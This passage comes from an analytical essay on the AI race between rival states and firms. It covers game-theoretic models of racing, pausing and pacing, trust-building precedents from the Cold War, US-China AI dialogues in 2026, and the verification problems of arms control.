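- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, here *K*, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which in the formulas makes a lead count for less.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins has none. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which at least 38% saw a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome. But these surveys measure the total risk from AI, and the model's figure should be the *extra* risk from racing, which nobody has surveyed or measured.

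The model produces four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** Both states race, and this is the only equilibrium.
- **Trust.** Joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, and this is the only equilibrium.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the follower races.

The paper's formulas give the boundaries between these worlds. For two level rivals they work out as follows:

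| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *K* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *K* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *K* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller or when it is less certain who would win it. In the first row, joint pausing becomes an equilibrium once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Many people would consider extinction far worse than that. But racing also remains an equilibrium until *K* is more than five times higher.

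Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races, requires a clear gap between the two states. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Subversion then occurs for values of *K* between about 1.4 and 3.6. The follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by cutting corners, while the leader is still the favourite and prefers not to add to the danger. A large lead can therefore make it safe for the leader to pause and give the follower a reason to keep racing.

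Safe Harmony is the most hopeful of the four, but it depends on the formulas' questionable assumption that a state that pauses can still win. In the first row's setting, a state that pauses alone against a level rival wins 18% of the time, and if both pause, one of them still wins. This looks more like careful development than the moratorium in the paper's subtitle. If a state that paused alone had no chance of winning, joint racing would be an equilibrium at every value of *K*, because the rival would create the danger anyway, as in the RAND model. A real halt between level rivals therefore seems to fit the Trust world at best.

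### Keeping AI in step with safety research

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies endorsed an alternative to both racing and pausing, which is to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. That month, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this option in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk per unit of time (the hazard) may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

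A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing from the threshold in a single "effective hazard", *λ*. They then compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race whatever happens. In the other, "pacing", firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed *g*, and a leader may slow down or pause until its rival catches up. There are three regions:

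| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | only racing |
| between the two boundaries | racing and pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | only pacing |

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), since the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If that exceeds the hazard, the firms are better off racing together and have no reason to agree on restraint. A firm whose rival is certain to race will be hurt by the rival's progress whatever it does, so it compares the hazard with the whole of its own extra growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. In the middle region, where the hazard lies between these two amounts, both firms would rather pace together, but neither will slow down alone.

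Even a small advantage from racing can keep a race going. In one of the paper's illustrations, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of a determined racer gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival draws level and then races, and this 1.5% difference is enough to rule out slowing down.

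In this model, pacing remains possible even when rivalry is fiercer. As *β* approaches *α*, the firms gain almost nothing by advancing together and the lower boundary falls towards zero, so they could sustain pacing even at a very low hazard. The upper boundary does not move, so racing also remains an equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because the firms gain less by outrunning it. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

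### When progress is hidden

Those results assume that each firm sees the other's progress and can respond immediately. In the repeated game, that would mean very short rounds and a *δ* close to 1, so any C above R would be enough to sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh confirm this for a grim trigger. As long as the hazard is low enough for racing to be a credible threat, the firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both prefer it to a permanent race.

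Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for a time *L* before deploying it. If it races while its rival paces, it builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival finds out, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. Pacing remains impossible below the lower boundary and survives any delay above the upper one. Between the two boundaries, pacing can last only if the delay stays within some maximum.

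The longest tolerable delay is very sensitive to the danger. With *α*, *β* and *g* as above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the paper's formula implies that this delay shrinks to about a seventh when the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to find out much sooner what their rival is building. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could help them do so.

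But better monitoring can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that stop for good and learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, each firm may keep racing because the other would not respond in time, and disaster is then certain. In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, an immediate stop and an endless race are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

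When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because each now prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before stopping immediately is an equilibrium again. A government that paid for modest improvements in monitoring might therefore get no benefit, or even make things worse, until it paid for much larger ones.

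Both papers are about firms that maximise profit, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in footnotes that their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments should find pacing easier in one respect, because these firms lose only their profits in a disaster, while a government would presumably also count the lives lost. But *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finish line, and a firm that falls behind can always keep developing. A state that expects its rival's superintelligence to disarm it can't count on being able to continue, so the results don't answer the objection about a decisive breakout.

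### Telling offence from defence

Two governments that both prefer restraint can still end up in an arms race if each misreads the other's precautions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem. A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. In the notation used here, Jervis's argument is that cooperation becomes more likely as C or S rises, as T or R falls, and as each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate.

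He then asked how technology and geography affect those payoffs through two factors: whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. A border fortress protects the state that builds it but cannot invade anyone, so a neighbour need not respond, whereas a tank can be used for either attack or defence.

| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
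|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look different** | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | States can recognise an aggressor by its weapons, but must take an attack seriously |
| **They look alike** | States may alarm each other, but can afford to react slowly | Most dangerous: every build-up looks like preparation for an attack |

Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart because they are often the same systems. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors who wanted to separate military from civilian uses would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI recognisable, with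 watermarks or distinct hardware, than limit AI as a whole. That might calm fears about AI in ordinary weapons, but it would do less about superintelligence, which could be just as dangerous if a civilian laboratory built it.

AI belongs in Jervis's most dangerous box only if it also favours attack. In the same collection, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. If he is right, a state that discovers a breach has more time to respond, and the risk *b* of a decisive breakout is low enough for the threat of punishment to work. Offensive and defensive uses of AI would still be hard to tell apart, but mistakes about a rival's intentions would be less dangerous.

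### What leaders believe

No government knows the true values of *h*, *K* or *λ*, so each must act on its own estimates. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that even a false belief can be dangerous. A state that wrongly expects its rival to gain a disarming capability may attack to prevent it.

The two governments may also disagree about the benefits and dangers, although Abraham and colleagues assume that they agree. Suppose one government puts the expected harm at 3 and the other at 1, with everything else as in the example above. The second government will accelerate regardless of what the first does. The first can work this out, and since it prefers a race to restraining alone, it will accelerate too. Joint restraint is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the first government wants it.

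Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern but, like public calls for restraint, they are weak evidence about whether C exceeds T.

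Sarah Kreps suspects that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race could give rivals a clearer common view of the risks. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed makes developers cut corners. The models here only partly support Kreps. A clearer view helps restraint if the danger turns out to be greater than governments thought, but if it turns out to be smaller, T rises above C again.

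Even if the rivals fully agreed about the danger, no one could predict from that alone whether they would restrain themselves or race, because racing is usually still an equilibrium too. AI companies have described being in this position. *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Taken at face value, that puts mutual restraint (C) above racing while others hold back (T), which is a stronger claim than preferring a joint pause to a race. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that a pause would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither company paused as a result of that exchange, which is what an assurance game predicts for players who do not yet trust each other.

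## How rivals take the first steps

Rivals in an assurance game can keep racing even though both prefer joint restraint, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. The payoffs determine how much confidence each needs.

### The trust threshold

By the formula in the first section, a government does at least as well by restraining itself as by advancing if the chance *p* that its rival will hold back satisfies

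*p* ≥ (R − S)/[(C − T) + (R − S)].

Here C − T is what the government gains from restraint if its rival holds back too, and R − S is what it loses if the rival advances.

With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A government that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would most prefer that both hold back.

Taking a smaller step does not lower this threshold by itself. If a government offers to give up a tenth of its programme, the possible gain and the possible loss both shrink to about a tenth, so their ratio stays the same. But a small step can test the rival at little risk. Suppose both sides will race unless someone takes the step, and a rival that matches it is sure to join in full restraint afterwards. The government then risks losing 0.2 (a tenth of R − S) for a possible gain of 2.1 (a tenth of C −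 T, plus all of C − R). The step is worth taking if the chance that the rival matches it is above about 9%.

That result depends on the rival behaving the same way when the stakes are high. A rival planning a breakout would also match a token concession while it waited.

### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side's cooperation, an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference, and neither can tell which kind it faces. Promises do not help, because both kinds make them. A state can show that it is trustworthy through a costly signal, which is an act that a trustworthy state is willing to perform and an untrustworthy one would find too damaging to fake.

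Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy, and needs to be two-thirds sure. The odds must rise from 2:3 to 2:1, which is a threefold increase, so a gesture is enough only if a trustworthy rival is at least three times as likely to make it as an untrustworthy one. A speech in favour of peace leaves the estimate at 40%, because both kinds of rival are equally likely to give one. Both governments have to send signals, since even a trustworthy rival will show restraint only if it trusts the first government.

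The signal must also hurt an untrustworthy state more than a trustworthy one. With the payoffs above, a trustworthy state gains 2 by being trusted, because it gets C instead of R. Suppose an untrustworthy state would gain 3, because it could then advance alone for a payoff of 5. The signal works if the trustworthy state loses less than 2 by sending it and the untrustworthy state would lose more than 3. Wasting money would not work, since both would lose the same amount. Giving up equipment that is mainly useful for attack might work, because an untrustworthy state would lose more by doing so.

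One of Kydd's examples comes from December 1988, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks and 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet Union would have badly needed those units to invade Western Europe, but could spare them if it didn't plan to invade.

### Graduated concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical method a generation earlier, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side begins without waiting for a treaty and follows a few rules:

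- It announces each step publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
- It invites the rival to reply in kind but does not make the step conditional on a reply.
- It carries out the step on schedule, in a form the rival can see for itself.
- It keeps up the small steps for a while even if the rival does nothing, and takes larger ones only as the rival responds.
- It never gives up its ability to retaliate.

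The last rule makes the method safe to try, because S cannot fall very far while the first side can still retaliate. But it also makes the early steps less informative. By Kydd's reasoning, a hostile state could also make a concession that leaves it perfectly safe. Osgood's answer is to keep going, since a long series of steps is harder to fake than any one of them.

A state could follow this method with AI only if it had something to fall back on during the early steps. Nuclear weapons might serve as that fallback, unless superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner claims it can.

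### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The following summer, the two governments made a rapid series of moves. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described these moves in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a test of ideas like Osgood's.

| Date in 1963 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
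| 10 June | President Kennedy announces that the United States will not test in the atmosphere as long as others do not | |
| Following days | | Newspapers print the speech, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomes it and says he is ending production of strategic bombers |
| 20 June | Signs the hotline agreement | Signs the hotline agreement |
| 2 July | | Khrushchev proposes a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water |
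| 5 August | Signs the Partial Test Ban Treaty, with Britain | Signs the treaty |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union | |

The hotline was a teletype link, not a red telephone. It began working on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing, and an annex to the agreement set out its route and equipment. It was meant to help the two leaders explain themselves in a crisis, so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. The agreement did not limit any weapons.

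The sequence fits Osgood's rules well. Kennedy announced his step publicly, made it conditional only on others refraining too, and got replies within days. But his signal required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and had no urgent need for another. Khrushchev was relying on missiles, so he probably gave up little by ending bomber production. The Soviets had also accepted the hotline in principle in April, two months before Kennedy spoke.

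Both governments had other reasons to sign the treaty. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and a ban might make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. So the speech may have sped up an agreement that both sides already wanted, which is roughly what a first step should do in an assurance game. The episode is weaker evidence that such steps can win over a hostile rival.

In an earlier attempt, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended nuclear testing without a treaty from November 1958, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests that they had evidently prepared in advance. The 1963 treaty made it harder to resume tests above ground, but it did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

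The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty also placed no limit on warheads or missiles. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

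### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

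Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads for tactical missiles, to remove tactical weapons from ships, and to take bombers off alert. He went further by suspending nuclear tests for a year. After the Soviet Union broke up, Boris Yeltsin confirmed the promises for Russia in January 1992 and added to them. By May, Russia had brought home the tactical warheads stationed in the other former Soviet republics.

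A treaty on the same weapons could have taken years. The two sides moved so fast largely because neither had much use left for the weapons it gave up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that July, so the United States no longer needed shells in Germany to stop an invading army. Both governments also feared that warheads scattered across the collapsing Soviet Union would fall into the wrong hands. For these weapons C was already well above T, much as it was for biological weapons when Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969.

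Both sides kept the weapons they still valued. Gorbachev had offered to destroy all naval tactical weapons and put aircraft bombs into central storage if the United States did the same, but the Americans did not accept and kept several hundred bombs in Europe. Nothing prevented either country from building new tactical weapons, and there were no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. The American government has estimated that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads.

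These two cases give some support to the idea that announced steps can quickly start cooperation between governments that distrust each other, even without a treaty. In both, however, the rivals gave up things they could easily spare. A leading AI programme would be much harder to give up, because each government now regards it as a main source of future power.

### Talks on AI before 2026

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI several years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the project has produced research reports from each side and three more reports on terminology.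 The terminology work matters because two governments cannot notify each other of an "incident" until they agree on what one is.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, whatever their political differences. This is a participant's impression, and people who join such talks are probably more worried than most. The talks also commit neither government to anything.

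The official talks began in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and Xi appeared serious about an emergency channel for AI. The two governments sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, describes the Geneva talks more favorably, saying they made AI a standing item in the two governments' dialogue.

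In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each side remains free to use AI to detect missiles, plan strikes or pass on orders. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

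Neither side gave up much by making the statement, as neither had said it wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal". He says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

### The summits of 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. According to Xiao and colleagues, the two leaders agreed at the summit to start an official dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

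Mostly economic officials then took up the subject. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in September and called the talks very successful. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described them as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' existing trade consultations. Including AI in these consultations gives it a regular place on the agenda but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs.

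Xi visited the White House later that week. Afterwards each government published its own version of the result, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
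| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to the American account, both sides agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's text does not use it. Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the two texts appear to cover the same ground. The difference matters little unless someone later argues that an incident involving an ordinary AI system is not covered.

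Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger gap. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that one likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into computers in either country. Before either government can report such a case, he said, it needs domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

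The hotline of 1963 needed none of this, because each leader could decide for himself when to write. An AI channel has to deal with events that a government may not know about or understand. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, it may become harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A working channel could keep a false alarm from restarting a race, though it would not slow the race itself.

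In a speech on 10 November about what the administration wanted from the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (quoted at length in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel and warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

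Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

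Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he also said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

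This goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's remark, as Xinhua reported it, was about AI in general and did not mention the armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The word "major" is undefined, and a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has arguably taken part in the decision.

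The public result of the November exchange is therefore a spoken understanding about the military use of AI and a general Chinese statement about human control. Neither limits the building of more powerful systems. In Kydd's terms, both are promises that a state planning to race could make as easily as one that wanted to stop. They could still be a useful first step on Osgood's ladder if the two governments now set up the channel and exchange their testing methods.

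### What each side suspects

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" an American proposal to limit some capability as "a trap". This is understandable, because the United States leads in the most advanced AI and a freeze on development could make its lead permanent. It already withholds chips to slow China down, so a request for mutual limits can look like another way to do the same thing.

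Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese state media and commentators also suspected Washington had called for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected the US to tighten its controls on China whatever the talks produced. The chip rules issued on 16 November, three days before the summit, proved them right about the controls.

Many Chinese experts also think the United States is mainly responsible for the danger. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese companies are following a state-approved strategy of using AI in factories, robots and services, while the large American companies race to build AGI. If only one side is racing toward danger, Beijing can fairly ask why both have to slow down. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path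 to More Stability*, a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. In terms of the payoffs, Wang was asking the United States to give up T.

American sceptics doubt that China has so little interest in AGI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, says China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. If he is right, Chinese restraint would last only as long as the shortage. Remler wants Washington to enter talks with "clear-eyed expectations" based on its own interests.

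The sceptics also point to earlier negotiations, such as those over China's entry to the World Trade Organization. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing argued in such talks that it was behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted. Copying is another problem, because a country that slows down while its rival copies its work could lose its lead without gaining any safety. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to reproduce the abilities of American models, though it did not say that Beijing had approved them.

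Others object to the idea of limits. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. By November they were holding such talks, but the objection to limits remained. VOA reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said people had to watch the technology carefully. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from that week, in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

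Sources disagree on whether an American lead makes talks easier. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him room to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and VOA comments that this kind of competition complicates any talks. Both may be right, since a comfortable lead gives the United States less to fear from talking, even if China has more to lose by stopping when it is close behind.

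Two governments in an assurance game would have much the same suspicions if each put *p* below the threshold, so these suspicions do not show that either government prefers T to C. But one side's precaution can make the problem worse, as the chip controls do. They slow China down, which makes it less dangerous for the United States to restrain itself alone and so lowers the American threshold. But they also make Chinese leaders think that Washington wants a permanent advantage, which lowers their estimate of *p*. To work as a first step, a concession would have to at least partly correct that impression, and neither side has yet offered to give up much.

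### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States reassure China without slowing its own AI development. The proposal responds to the danger that a rival might attack to prevent the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. "Restraint" here means that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could.

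Patell and Guest expect the promise to be hard to believe for two reasons. One is the "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has since gained overwhelming power. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 3 by being trusted now but 50 once it had superintelligence. To be convincing, its promise would have to carry a penalty greater than 50, and hardly any government would accept one that large. Public promises carry a much smaller penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary.

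The other is the "type shift" problem. Kydd assumes that a trustworthy state stays trustworthy, but governments change, and power can change the people who hold it. Even if an American president makes a sincere promise, Beijing can infer little from it about how the next president will act.

However, the promise does not need to be perfect. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders give each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of all three is then one in eight. If American measures halve the chance of the last, the total falls to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent a war that would itself be enormously risky. Partial reassurance could therefore help as long as the rival is not certain of the threat.

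Patell and Guest therefore look beyond promises to what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to attack a rival's survival later. Their nearer-term options include:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave;
- using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities;
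- changing the rules on personnel, on the government's internal use of AI and on war powers.

More speculative mechanisms, such as holding something valuable in escrow, would need technology that does not yet exist. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain new powers, and more feasible when its capabilities and intentions are uncertain.

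Some Americans would call any of this a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting for its own benefit, because a preventive war would be ruinous even if the country won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. The argument is persuasive about motive, but the race would continue, and a promise not to use superintelligence against China would not reduce the danger that nobody can control it.

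### Reassurance with resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Michael Mazarr wants both countries to make promises of this kind and to depend less on them. He is responding to a proposal that rivals should threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. He thinks such threats would make both countries quick to attack, because neither could tell when the other had reached the point that justified one.

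Mazarr's alternative has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather better intelligence on AI progress and accidents. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also make its society and infrastructure much harder to damage, which Mazarr considers the most important part, by protecting power and water systems, improving computer security, and spreading out or hiding its AI facilities.

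Resilience lowers the trust threshold by raising S. A country that can withstand whatever a more advanced rival might do to it has less to lose by holding back alone. If S rises from 0 to 1 in the example above, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. It would fall less if resilience also made the race less harmful, since that would raise R. A government can also build resilience without anyone else's consent, and much of it threatens nobody.

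Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. He argues that however capable AI becomes, discoveries will still need testing and factories will still take time to build. But he accepts that leaders might believe sudden dominance is possible and act on that belief even if it is wrong, and that crossing a single profound threshold could change everything. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a country may not have time to become resilient.

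The mutual restraint in his plan also covers only attacks, not development, and the instruction to keep investing could sustain the race that makes each side nervous. The steps that protect AI facilities from attack may also hinder a later agreement to limit them, because hiding an American data centre from Chinese missiles also hides it from Chinese inspectors.

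## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A state can let its rival's inspectors in to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but what they see may show the rival where to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

Coe and Vaynman note that two rivals could save the expense of an arms race by agreeing on whatever balance of power the race would have produced anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect it. They ask why states refuse inspections even when they have nothing forbidden to hide.

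Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare but do not count the agreements. Vaynman later counted them in *Enemies in Agreement* and found about 225 worldwide since 1713, or fewer than three every four years. Her count is generous, since it includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners of wars imposed on losers.

### How much openness a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. A breach that the watcher discovers ends the deal and leads to an arms race or war. Four quantities decide whether the first state will comply:

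- *q* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one round.
- *t* is the chance that the watcher detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.
- *V* is what the deal is worth to the state that could arm, compared with the conflict that follows a breach.
- *W* is what the new weapon is worth to it, compared with the same conflict.

A cheat loses the deal if its programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the watcher catches it first. It gains the weapon only if the programme succeeds. Leaving out the cost of the programme and any discounting of the next round, the state complies if

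[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)]*V* ≥ *qW*,

which means that the chance of detection must be at least

*t* = *q*(*W* − *V*)/[(1 − *q*)*V*].

Suppose that *V* is 2, *W* is 6 and a programme has a 10% chance of success per round. The watcher needs a 22% chance of detecting it. If technical progress raises the chance of success to 20%, the watcher needs a 50% chance of detection. If the chance of success stays at 10% but the weapon becomes more valuable, with *W* at 10, the watcher needs 44%.

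Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It explains why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to check than a limit of zero. A few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that has a hundred of its own, so *W* is smaller and the watcher can safely miss more. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about the arms treaties of the 1980s.

Sometimes spies and satellites are enough to meet the requirement, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the state that could arm helps the other monitor it by admitting inspectors or reporting what it has.

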